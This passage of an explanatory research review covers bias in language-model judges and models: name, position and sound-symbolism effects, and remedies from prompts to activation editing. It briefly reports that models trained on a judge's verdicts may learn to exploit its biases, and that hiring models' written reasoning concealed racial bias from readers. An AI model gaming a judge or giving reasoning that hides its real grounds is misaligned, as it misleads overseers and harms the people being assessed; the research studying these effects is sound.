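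This calculation assumes that the option with the cue has a 60% chance of being chosen in every comparison. But a judge could also choose that option every time in 60% of pairs and never in the rest, and then repeating the request would change nothing. Real judges can come close to this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between a judge's errors on repeated requests. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Repetition will therefore strengthen a bias or leave it roughly unchanged, depending on the judge.

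Position bias also persists when a model repeats the same judgment. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's votes on 21 of 29 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 of 29, which could be chance.

### What each remedy fixes

Hiding names is the most direct remedy, and it works for both persistent and document-specific bias. The evaluator has to hide every name, since a file without one may score lower than a file with a human name. Other clues can remain in the text, such as the writer's style or the stereotyped descriptions in the résumé experiment. With plain filenames, GPT scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 0.55 points higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. Hiding names is also impossible when the model's task is to choose between brand names.

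Removing a cue works better than telling the judge to ignore it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that GPT-5.5 chose an answer with added source citations over the same answer without them 86% of the time in one set of questions. Strict instructions to ignore citations stopped this favouritism, but they also made judges miss real differences. In one test, the answer with citations left out a step in the reasoning, so the answer without them was better. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time and nearly always declared a tie. When a first step removed the citations and a second step compared the remaining text, the three commercial judges were right at least 97% of the time. However, the first step also noted any missing reasoning, so it may have done part of the judging, and the procedure cost more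 than five times as much.

Swapping the order of the options and combining the two verdicts cancels a constant advantage for one position. This is clearly necessary, since the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found that telling older models the order was random did not help. But swapping does not remove a bias for or against an option's name, because the name moves with the option.

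Scoring each essay under both names can cancel the advantage a name gives. Suppose two essays deserve 5.8 and 5.9, and the name on the first adds 0.2 points. The first wins by 6.0 to 5.9. If the judge scores both essays under both names, the averages are 5.9 and 6.0, and the better essay wins. Xu and colleagues explain that repeating the comparison with the original names would not help, because a preference for the name and a judgment of higher quality would produce exactly the same choices. Showing the same essay under both names separates the two. Evaluators can also swap names as a quick check, and a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, recommends running a question with and without the source. The method needs at least twice as many requests, and it fails when a name is tied to the content, as when a résumé mentions a women's football team.

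Varying the wording of the question reduces the effect of any one phrase, such as "put first", which can lead a model to choose alphabetically. It can't remove a preference that the model shows under most wordings, such as the one for recently popular names that Blumer and colleagues found.

Mixing judges from different developers helps when their biases partly cancel out. In the filename study, models' names changed the average scores given by GPT, Claude and Gemini by −0.03, +0.25 and −0.16 points, so a panel of all three would have added only 0.02. The name Sergey raised all three judges' scores, so the panel would still have added 0.15. Mixing also dilutes favouritism towards related models, which *PRIMEAPE* found in nine of twelve combinations of judge and writer. However, Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors had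 been independent. Models trained on similar text may well favour some of the same names.

Allowing ties gives the judge an alternative to choosing on an irrelevant cue, but some judges often don't use it. When the judges in *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared a response with itself, Qwen declared a tie 99.6% of the time and Nemotron only 42.3%. Zarei and colleagues found that a tie option alone often made verdicts less consistent when the order of the summaries was swapped, because judges switched between a winner and a tie. Combining the tie option with a written assessment of each summary before the verdict cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%, but the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The ties still have to be settled, and software that takes the first option on the list brings position bias back. Drawing lots or asking a person would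 avoid this.

### From a judge's taste to the next model

A biased judge can also affect future models, because developers often let a judge pick the preferred answers for post-training. If the judge slightly prefers stories whose heroine is called Luna, that name will appear more often in the preferred answers, and the new model may learn to use it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models trained this way may learn to exploit a judge's biases instead of improving their answers.

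Training could strengthen a small preference, much as majority voting does. In the standard theory behind direct preference optimisation, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of an answer by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* controls how far the model can move from its starting point. If an answer with a certain cue is chosen 60% of the time over an equally good answer without it, the cue is worth a reward of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, two answers that were equally likely at first would end up with odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of the one with the cue. Real training usually stops far short of this ideal, so the actual effect would probably be much smaller.

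Some evidence suggests that preference data can pass on bad judgment. Lai and colleagues trained two small models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and tested them as judges. The error rate rose from 14.3% to 20.6% for Mistral and from 21.5% to 23.2% for Llama. When the researchers rewrote the losing answers to appeal to known biases, so that the models learned to reject such answers, the rates fell to 13.3% and 20.3%. The experiment did not trace any particular taste from a judge to a new model.

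Nobody seems to have shown that a preference for certain sounds or personal names passes from a judge to a model trained on its verdicts. The closest result for names is Parikh's indirect evidence that GPT-4o passed on its favourite brands in this way, but that concerns which brands a model recommends, not how their names sound. To test this, researchers could have a model known to prefer soft-sounding names judge the same answers twice, with the names hidden the second time, and train a copy of another model on each set of verdicts. If only the copy trained on the first set then favoured soft-sounding names that were absent from that training, the preference must have come from the judge.

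## Telling a bias from useful knowledge

Hiding a cue from a model also hides any useful information in it, and some cues are quite informative. In *Sound symbolism in Japanese names*, two computer programs given only the sounds of a name could tell men's names from women's about 76% and 77% of the time. English names show similar patterns. *Sex-Biased Sound Symbolism in English-Language First Names* (Pitcher, Mesoudi and McElligott, 2013) found that popular men's names more often contain sounds that people associate with large size, as in "Thomas". According to *Using artificial intelligence to explore sound symbolic expressions of gender*, vowels make up 45% of the average American woman's name and 40% of the average man's. Names vary so much that a random woman's name would have a larger share of vowels than a random man's only about 65% of the time. Still, a model that continues a sentence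 about "Pelcra" with "she" is using a real pattern in names.

Names are also evidence of race and ethnicity, though the evidence is uneven. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini classified 2,000 US voters, 500 from each of four groups. Given full names, it labelled 92% of the voters and got 80% of those right, or about 73% of all voters. Random guessing would get 25%. But among the Black voters it labelled, it was right about only 43% when given only first names and 32% when given only surnames.

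Word forms carry much less information. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Probing Cross-Family Sound Symbolism in 27 Languages*, collected 15 words for "small" and 15 for "large" in each language. They tested a program on each language after training it on the other 26. It correctly identified a word's meaning from its sounds 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that lost its association between vowels and size would therefore lose a little knowledge about real vocabulary.

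### Shared expectations can be wrong

People can agree about what a cue means and all be wrong. *How people judge your personality based on your name* (Warren, 2019) describes three experiments by the psychologist David Sidhu and colleagues, with 180 participants in total. Participants expected someone with a smooth-sounding name, such as Lauren, to be more agreeable, and someone with an abrupt-sounding name, such as Katie, to be more extraverted. They had similar expectations about made-up names like "Mauren" and "Tatie", so memories of real Laurens and Katies probably don't fully explain the results.

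The researchers then gave personality questionnaires to more than 1,000 people and found no real evidence that their traits matched the sounds of their names. A link too weak for this study to detect could still exist, but it would be useless for judging an individual.

Many experiments score a language model by how closely it agrees with people. A model that had learned to expect people named Lauren to be agreeable would do well on such a test, but the high score would only show that it had copied people's mistake. Researchers have to compare an association with the facts to find out whether it is knowledge or bias.

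### A test that adds evidence

Often nobody has those facts. It is still possible to check whether a model uses a cue sensibly. A sensible judge treats a weak cue as a prior, which is a first estimate that later evidence corrects:

rating = (*w* × prior + *n* × evidence) / (*w* + *n*)

Here *w* is the weight of the prior and *n* is the weight of the evidence. Suppose a model sees only the names of two applicants and rates one 6 and the other 7. It then reads identical references for both, which point to a rating of 5. If the prior has a weight of 1 and the references have a weight of 4, the new ratings are

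(1 × 6 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 5.2 and (1 × 7 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 5.4

The gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2. If the model had rated the applicants 5 and 6 after reading the references, the gap would still be 1.0. The name would then be adding a fixed bonus whatever other information the model had, so it could not be working as a prior.

A model may do some of each, so a good experiment would add evidence in several steps. This table shows the gap for a pure prior, a fixed bonus of 1.0, and a prior worth 0.7 combined with a fixed bonus of 0.3:

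| Weight of evidence | Prior only | Fixed bonus only | Prior and fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the last column, the gap falls quickly and then levels off towards 0.3. No amount of evidence would remove the remaining 0.3, so it is the hardest part of the gap to defend as useful knowledge.

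The influence of a mistaken prior also shrinks as evidence is added, so a shrinking gap does not show that the prior was accurate. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, analyse a mathematical model of pay in which employers may misjudge a group's skills. Better information about individual workers makes these mistakes matter less, which tends to help groups that employers underestimate and hurt those they overestimate. One remedy for a wrong prior is therefore to collect more evidence about each person, without removing any existing information.

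The test is less useful for yes/no decisions, because a prior about a yes/no fact multiplies the odds by a constant, and a fixed bonus can do the same. In the experiment by An and colleagues, Mistral accepted 53% of "somewhat qualified" White men and 43% of equally qualified White women, so the men's odds were about 1.5 times the women's. Names seemed to lose their influence when the applicants were "highly qualified", but the high acceptance rate could have hidden the same advantage, since multiplying the odds by 1.5 would only raise a rate of 98% to 98.7%. Ratings that stay away from the ends of the scale avoid this problem.

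### What happens when evidence arrives

People seem to use the sound of a name as a prior, though an inaccurate one. Sidhu and Pexman's *What's in a Name?* describes experiments in which participants chose which of two names suited a job advertisement. They preferred smooth-sounding names such as Liam for jobs that called for someone honest or agreeable. Photographs of the candidates weakened the effect of the names, and videos of job interviews removed it. Similarly, adding a few qualifications removed most of the effect of elite surnames on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of intelligence.

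*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports the most thorough test on recent models. It put the names of 995 famous people into short texts about ordinary people, and compared them with matched names that were not famous. Three models had to label the person's occupation, age and country using only the text. When the text contradicted the facts about the famous person, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model gave those facts instead.

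When the text left out a person's occupation, age or country, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age 14.9% and country 6.8%. It never did this for the invented names used as a comparison, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did it for any name. Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the famous person. The names therefore worked as an accurate prior that gave way to decisive evidence. Using that prior was still a mistake, because the task was to report only what the text supported. Wang and Song compared only missing evidence with decisive evidence, so their results do not show how quickly a name loses influence as the evidence gets stronger.

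In a second task, the models rated applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. When a profile mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised the rating by 0.28 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The GPT result was not reliable in a separate check on 695 of the names.

An irrelevant sentence saying that the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the profile was sparse, but lowered it by 0.25 when the profile gave the person's job, age and income. A prior should have less effect as evidence accumulates, but here the effect reversed. The model may have treated the sentence as a small advantage when it had little else to go on, and as padding in a fuller profile.

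Most experiments with names use only one level of evidence, so this test cannot settle what their results mean. The filename experiment suggests a bias, because names changed the scores even though the judges had the whole text, which should be enough to rate its quality. But the names could also be acting as a prior that would have a larger effect if the judges had less text. Running the same experiment with one paragraph, half the text and the full text would show whether the effect shrinks. When an explicit rule decides the case, only the evidence matters, as in the loan decisions that emotional stories failed to change.

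### Accurate but unusable, and matters of taste

A cue can be forbidden even if it is accurate and loses influence as it should. Morla and colleagues base their lending test on the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. A lender can't justify such discrimination by showing that a group's average record helps to predict repayment. In medicine, by contrast, a patient's age and sex can change what a symptom means, and a doctor who ignored them would give worse care.

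Relying on a prior also raises a question of fairness, because it has the most influence on judgments of people about whom there is little evidence. A lender judges a young borrower with no credit history by other people's records until the borrower can build their own, and a refusal may prevent them from doing so.

Matters of taste, such as the choice of a baby name, may have no true answer. The test becomes useful if the question is which name a particular couple would prefer, because the couple's other favourite names are evidence that should outweigh the model's own preference.

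### Countries that do not exist

Invented things have no history for a model to know. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used this to study national bias. They gave models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which had acted more justifiably. To cancel other influences, they swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which had acted less justifiably. Their score is

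score = log *P*(the country) − log *P*(its opponent)

where *P* is the probability that the model chooses each one. A score of 0 is neutral, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favour.

Four of the eight invented names suggested a particular language or region. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured Zhaodong most, at +0.88 (odds of about 2.4 to 1 for it), and Bretherland least, at −1.03 (about 2.8 to 1 against). Mistral, from a French company, favoured Bretherland most and put Zhaodong well below neutral.

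The two models made opposite judgments from the same names, so at least one of them must be wrong. Someone could defend either result on its own as a prior, since a country with a Chinese-looking name might resemble China.

Bladon and Bent describe the names as phonetic cues, but the models received only text. "Zhao" is a common Chinese surname, Zhaodong is a real city in north-eastern China, and "Bretherland" looks a lot like "Netherlands", so the models may have recognised parts of the names without using their sound. The result is good evidence of a bias based on the nationality a name suggests, but little evidence about the effect of soft or spiky letters.

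### Where the preference comes from

Bladon and Bent also compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, using real countries. Post-training moved the score away from China in all three Western models and towards it in three of the four Chinese ones, so six of the seven moved in the direction that the developer's home country would suggest. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Its score rose from −0.15, which is indistinguishable from neutral, to +2.91, multiplying the odds in China's favour by about 21.

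These results suggest that post-training is an important source of such preferences, at least in Qwen. Base models may still have preferences that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out. Mistral's base model, for example, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. GLM's base model was far from neutral, though its training data may have included some instruction-style examples. Bladon and Bent could not tell which stage of post-training caused the shifts or whether any developer intended them. They tested the invented names only on post-trained models, so nobody knows whether Qwen's base model would also have favoured Zhaodong.

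One plausible explanation is that a model learns from ordinary text that "Zhaodong" looks Chinese, which is useful knowledge, and learns in post-training to prefer whatever looks Chinese. This would fit two earlier results, in which direct preference optimisation strengthened models' brand recommendations and their tendency to act on valence. If it is right, developers could correct the preference in post-training without making the model forget what Chinese names look like.

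### Telling a model to be fair

The simplest way to try to remove a bias while keeping useful knowledge is to ask the model not to use the bias. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell, but about 44% of it remained when they asked which country had acted more justifiably, and 64% when they asked which had acted less justifiably.

Instructions that work in a simple test can fail in a more realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests four anti-bias prompts on models screening job applicants. In simple tests, the prompts brought racial and gender bias close to zero. But when Karvonen and Marks added a description of the company from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite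 the same prompts. The gaps of up to 12 points mentioned earlier, which always favoured Black and female applicants, come from the same experiments.

Asking the models to reason first removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read it would not have found the bias.

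Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can answer as it would have done without knowing someone's race or gender. They used 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and recorded the log-odds of "yes". They then measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave when race and gender were missing from the prompt:

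| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the information, even though the average differences between groups mostly got smaller. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction and women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it did not have the information. Some of the extra distance comes from a general shift towards "yes", which need not favour any group. Large changes in log-odds also matter little when a model is already almost certain. Even so, these models clearly could not work out what they would have said without the information.

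A better method let the model consult a copy of itself that had never seen the person's race or gender. When Christian and Mazor supplied the copy's answer, both models usually followed it, and neither showed a significant bias for or against any group. This method hides race and gender for one decision but leaves them available for others. However, it requires an extra request, and when the choice was left to the models, they consulted a copy at most 35% of the time.

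*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking a model that question after it has answered. In one example, GPT-4o had assigned "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills repeated each example more than ten times with similar results, but did not measure how much bias would remain in a revised answer. The examples also included only answers with known problems. A model that conceded just as readily after a good answer would lose accuracy, so a fair test would need to include good answers.

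Instructions can have unexpected drawbacks. Wang and Song added a reminder that the person in the text might only share a name with someone famous. This stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in missing details, but its accuracy on genders that the text did make clear fell from 86% to 78%. Replacing the name with a placeholder also stopped the model from filling in details, and raised that accuracy to 100%. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place backfired, raising the share of unsupported occupations by 8.7 percentage points. The model's guesses were nearly always true of the famous person, so a demand for accuracy may have encouraged them.

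A model can treat people unequally by avoiding a sensitive subject. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes models that had to decide how much to trust a person's report. In the most extreme case, the models declined to assess the person 46% of the time when the prompt described the person as Black and 9% when it said white. When they did make an assessment, they trusted the Black person slightly more. Measuring only those assessments would have missed most of the difference.

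### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing a model's internal activity. They averaged this activity over texts about Black people and texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read an application, they adjusted its internal state *v* at every token and layer:

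new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction, with a length of 1, *v* · *u* is the state's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were 2 and 4, for example, every state would move to 3. The applicants' states would then no longer differ along that direction, and the parts of each state at right angles to it would stay the same.

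This reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the method also worked on real résumés. It even reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, a clue that hiding names would not have removed.

Removing information about race or gender lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Moving every state to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. MMLU may also miss the main drawback, since few of its questions depend on knowing a particular person's race or gender. Without this information, a model might do worse at choosing pronouns or giving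 medical advice, so it would make sense to remove it only for tasks such as screening applicants. Most users of commercial models can't do this because it requires access to the model's internals.

These are the results for each method. The figures come from different tasks, so they do not give a strict ranking:

| Method | Remaining bias | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias prompts (Karvonen and Marks) | Near zero in simple tests, up to 12 points in realistic ones | None reported |
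| Request for neutrality (Bladon and Bent) | 44% to 64% of Qwen's original preference | None reported |
| Asking "could you be wrong?" (Hills) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Answer from a blinded copy (Christian and Mazor) | No significant group bias | At least one extra request |
| Removal inside the model (Karvonen and Marks) | Below 2.5 points | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU |

### Whether removal could work for sound or valence

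Nobody seems to have tried this method on biases caused by the sound or valence of a name. For valence, the first step looks possible, because Radwan and colleagues found a direction that separates good feelings from bad ones in most of the models they tested. But models use valence for many things. A model needs it to understand a complaint or a bad review, and the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded when a dose of Tylenol became dangerous. Removing valence everywhere could make a product with terrible reviews look better, as well as one with an ugly name.

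A narrower edit might change valence only at the tokens of the product's name. This would probably remove little knowledge about an invented brand, but it would remove a useful warning from a word like "arsenic", which is unpleasant because the substance is poisonous. Someone would still have to decide which names have associations worth keeping. The edit could also fail if the model had already copied the valence to later tokens in a form that the chosen direction did not capture.

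Sound is harder to neutralise because there is no single contrast to remove. McLaughlin and colleagues found a separate direction for each speech sound, and neutralising all of them would probably ruin a model's ability to rhyme. Neutralising the quality that the letters suggest, such as size, would be better, again only at the name's tokens, so that the model could still use size to tell a van from a bicycle.

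Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that training can remove one kind of information from a network while keeping another. They trained a small network to keep information about whether a word meant "small" or "large" while discarding clues to how closely related its language was to the one under test. A classifier then identified a language's level of relatedness, out of three, only 34.0% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, but the network still predicted size with the 54.4% accuracy given earlier. Simpler programs without this constraint predicted size slightly better on average, so the network may have lost some information about size as well.

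That network was tiny and had only one task to preserve. In a full language model, researchers could check for damage with minimal pairs. After a successful edit, the model would give the same safety rating to identical products called "Brev" and "Brov", but could still rhyme each name and tell a good review from a bad one.
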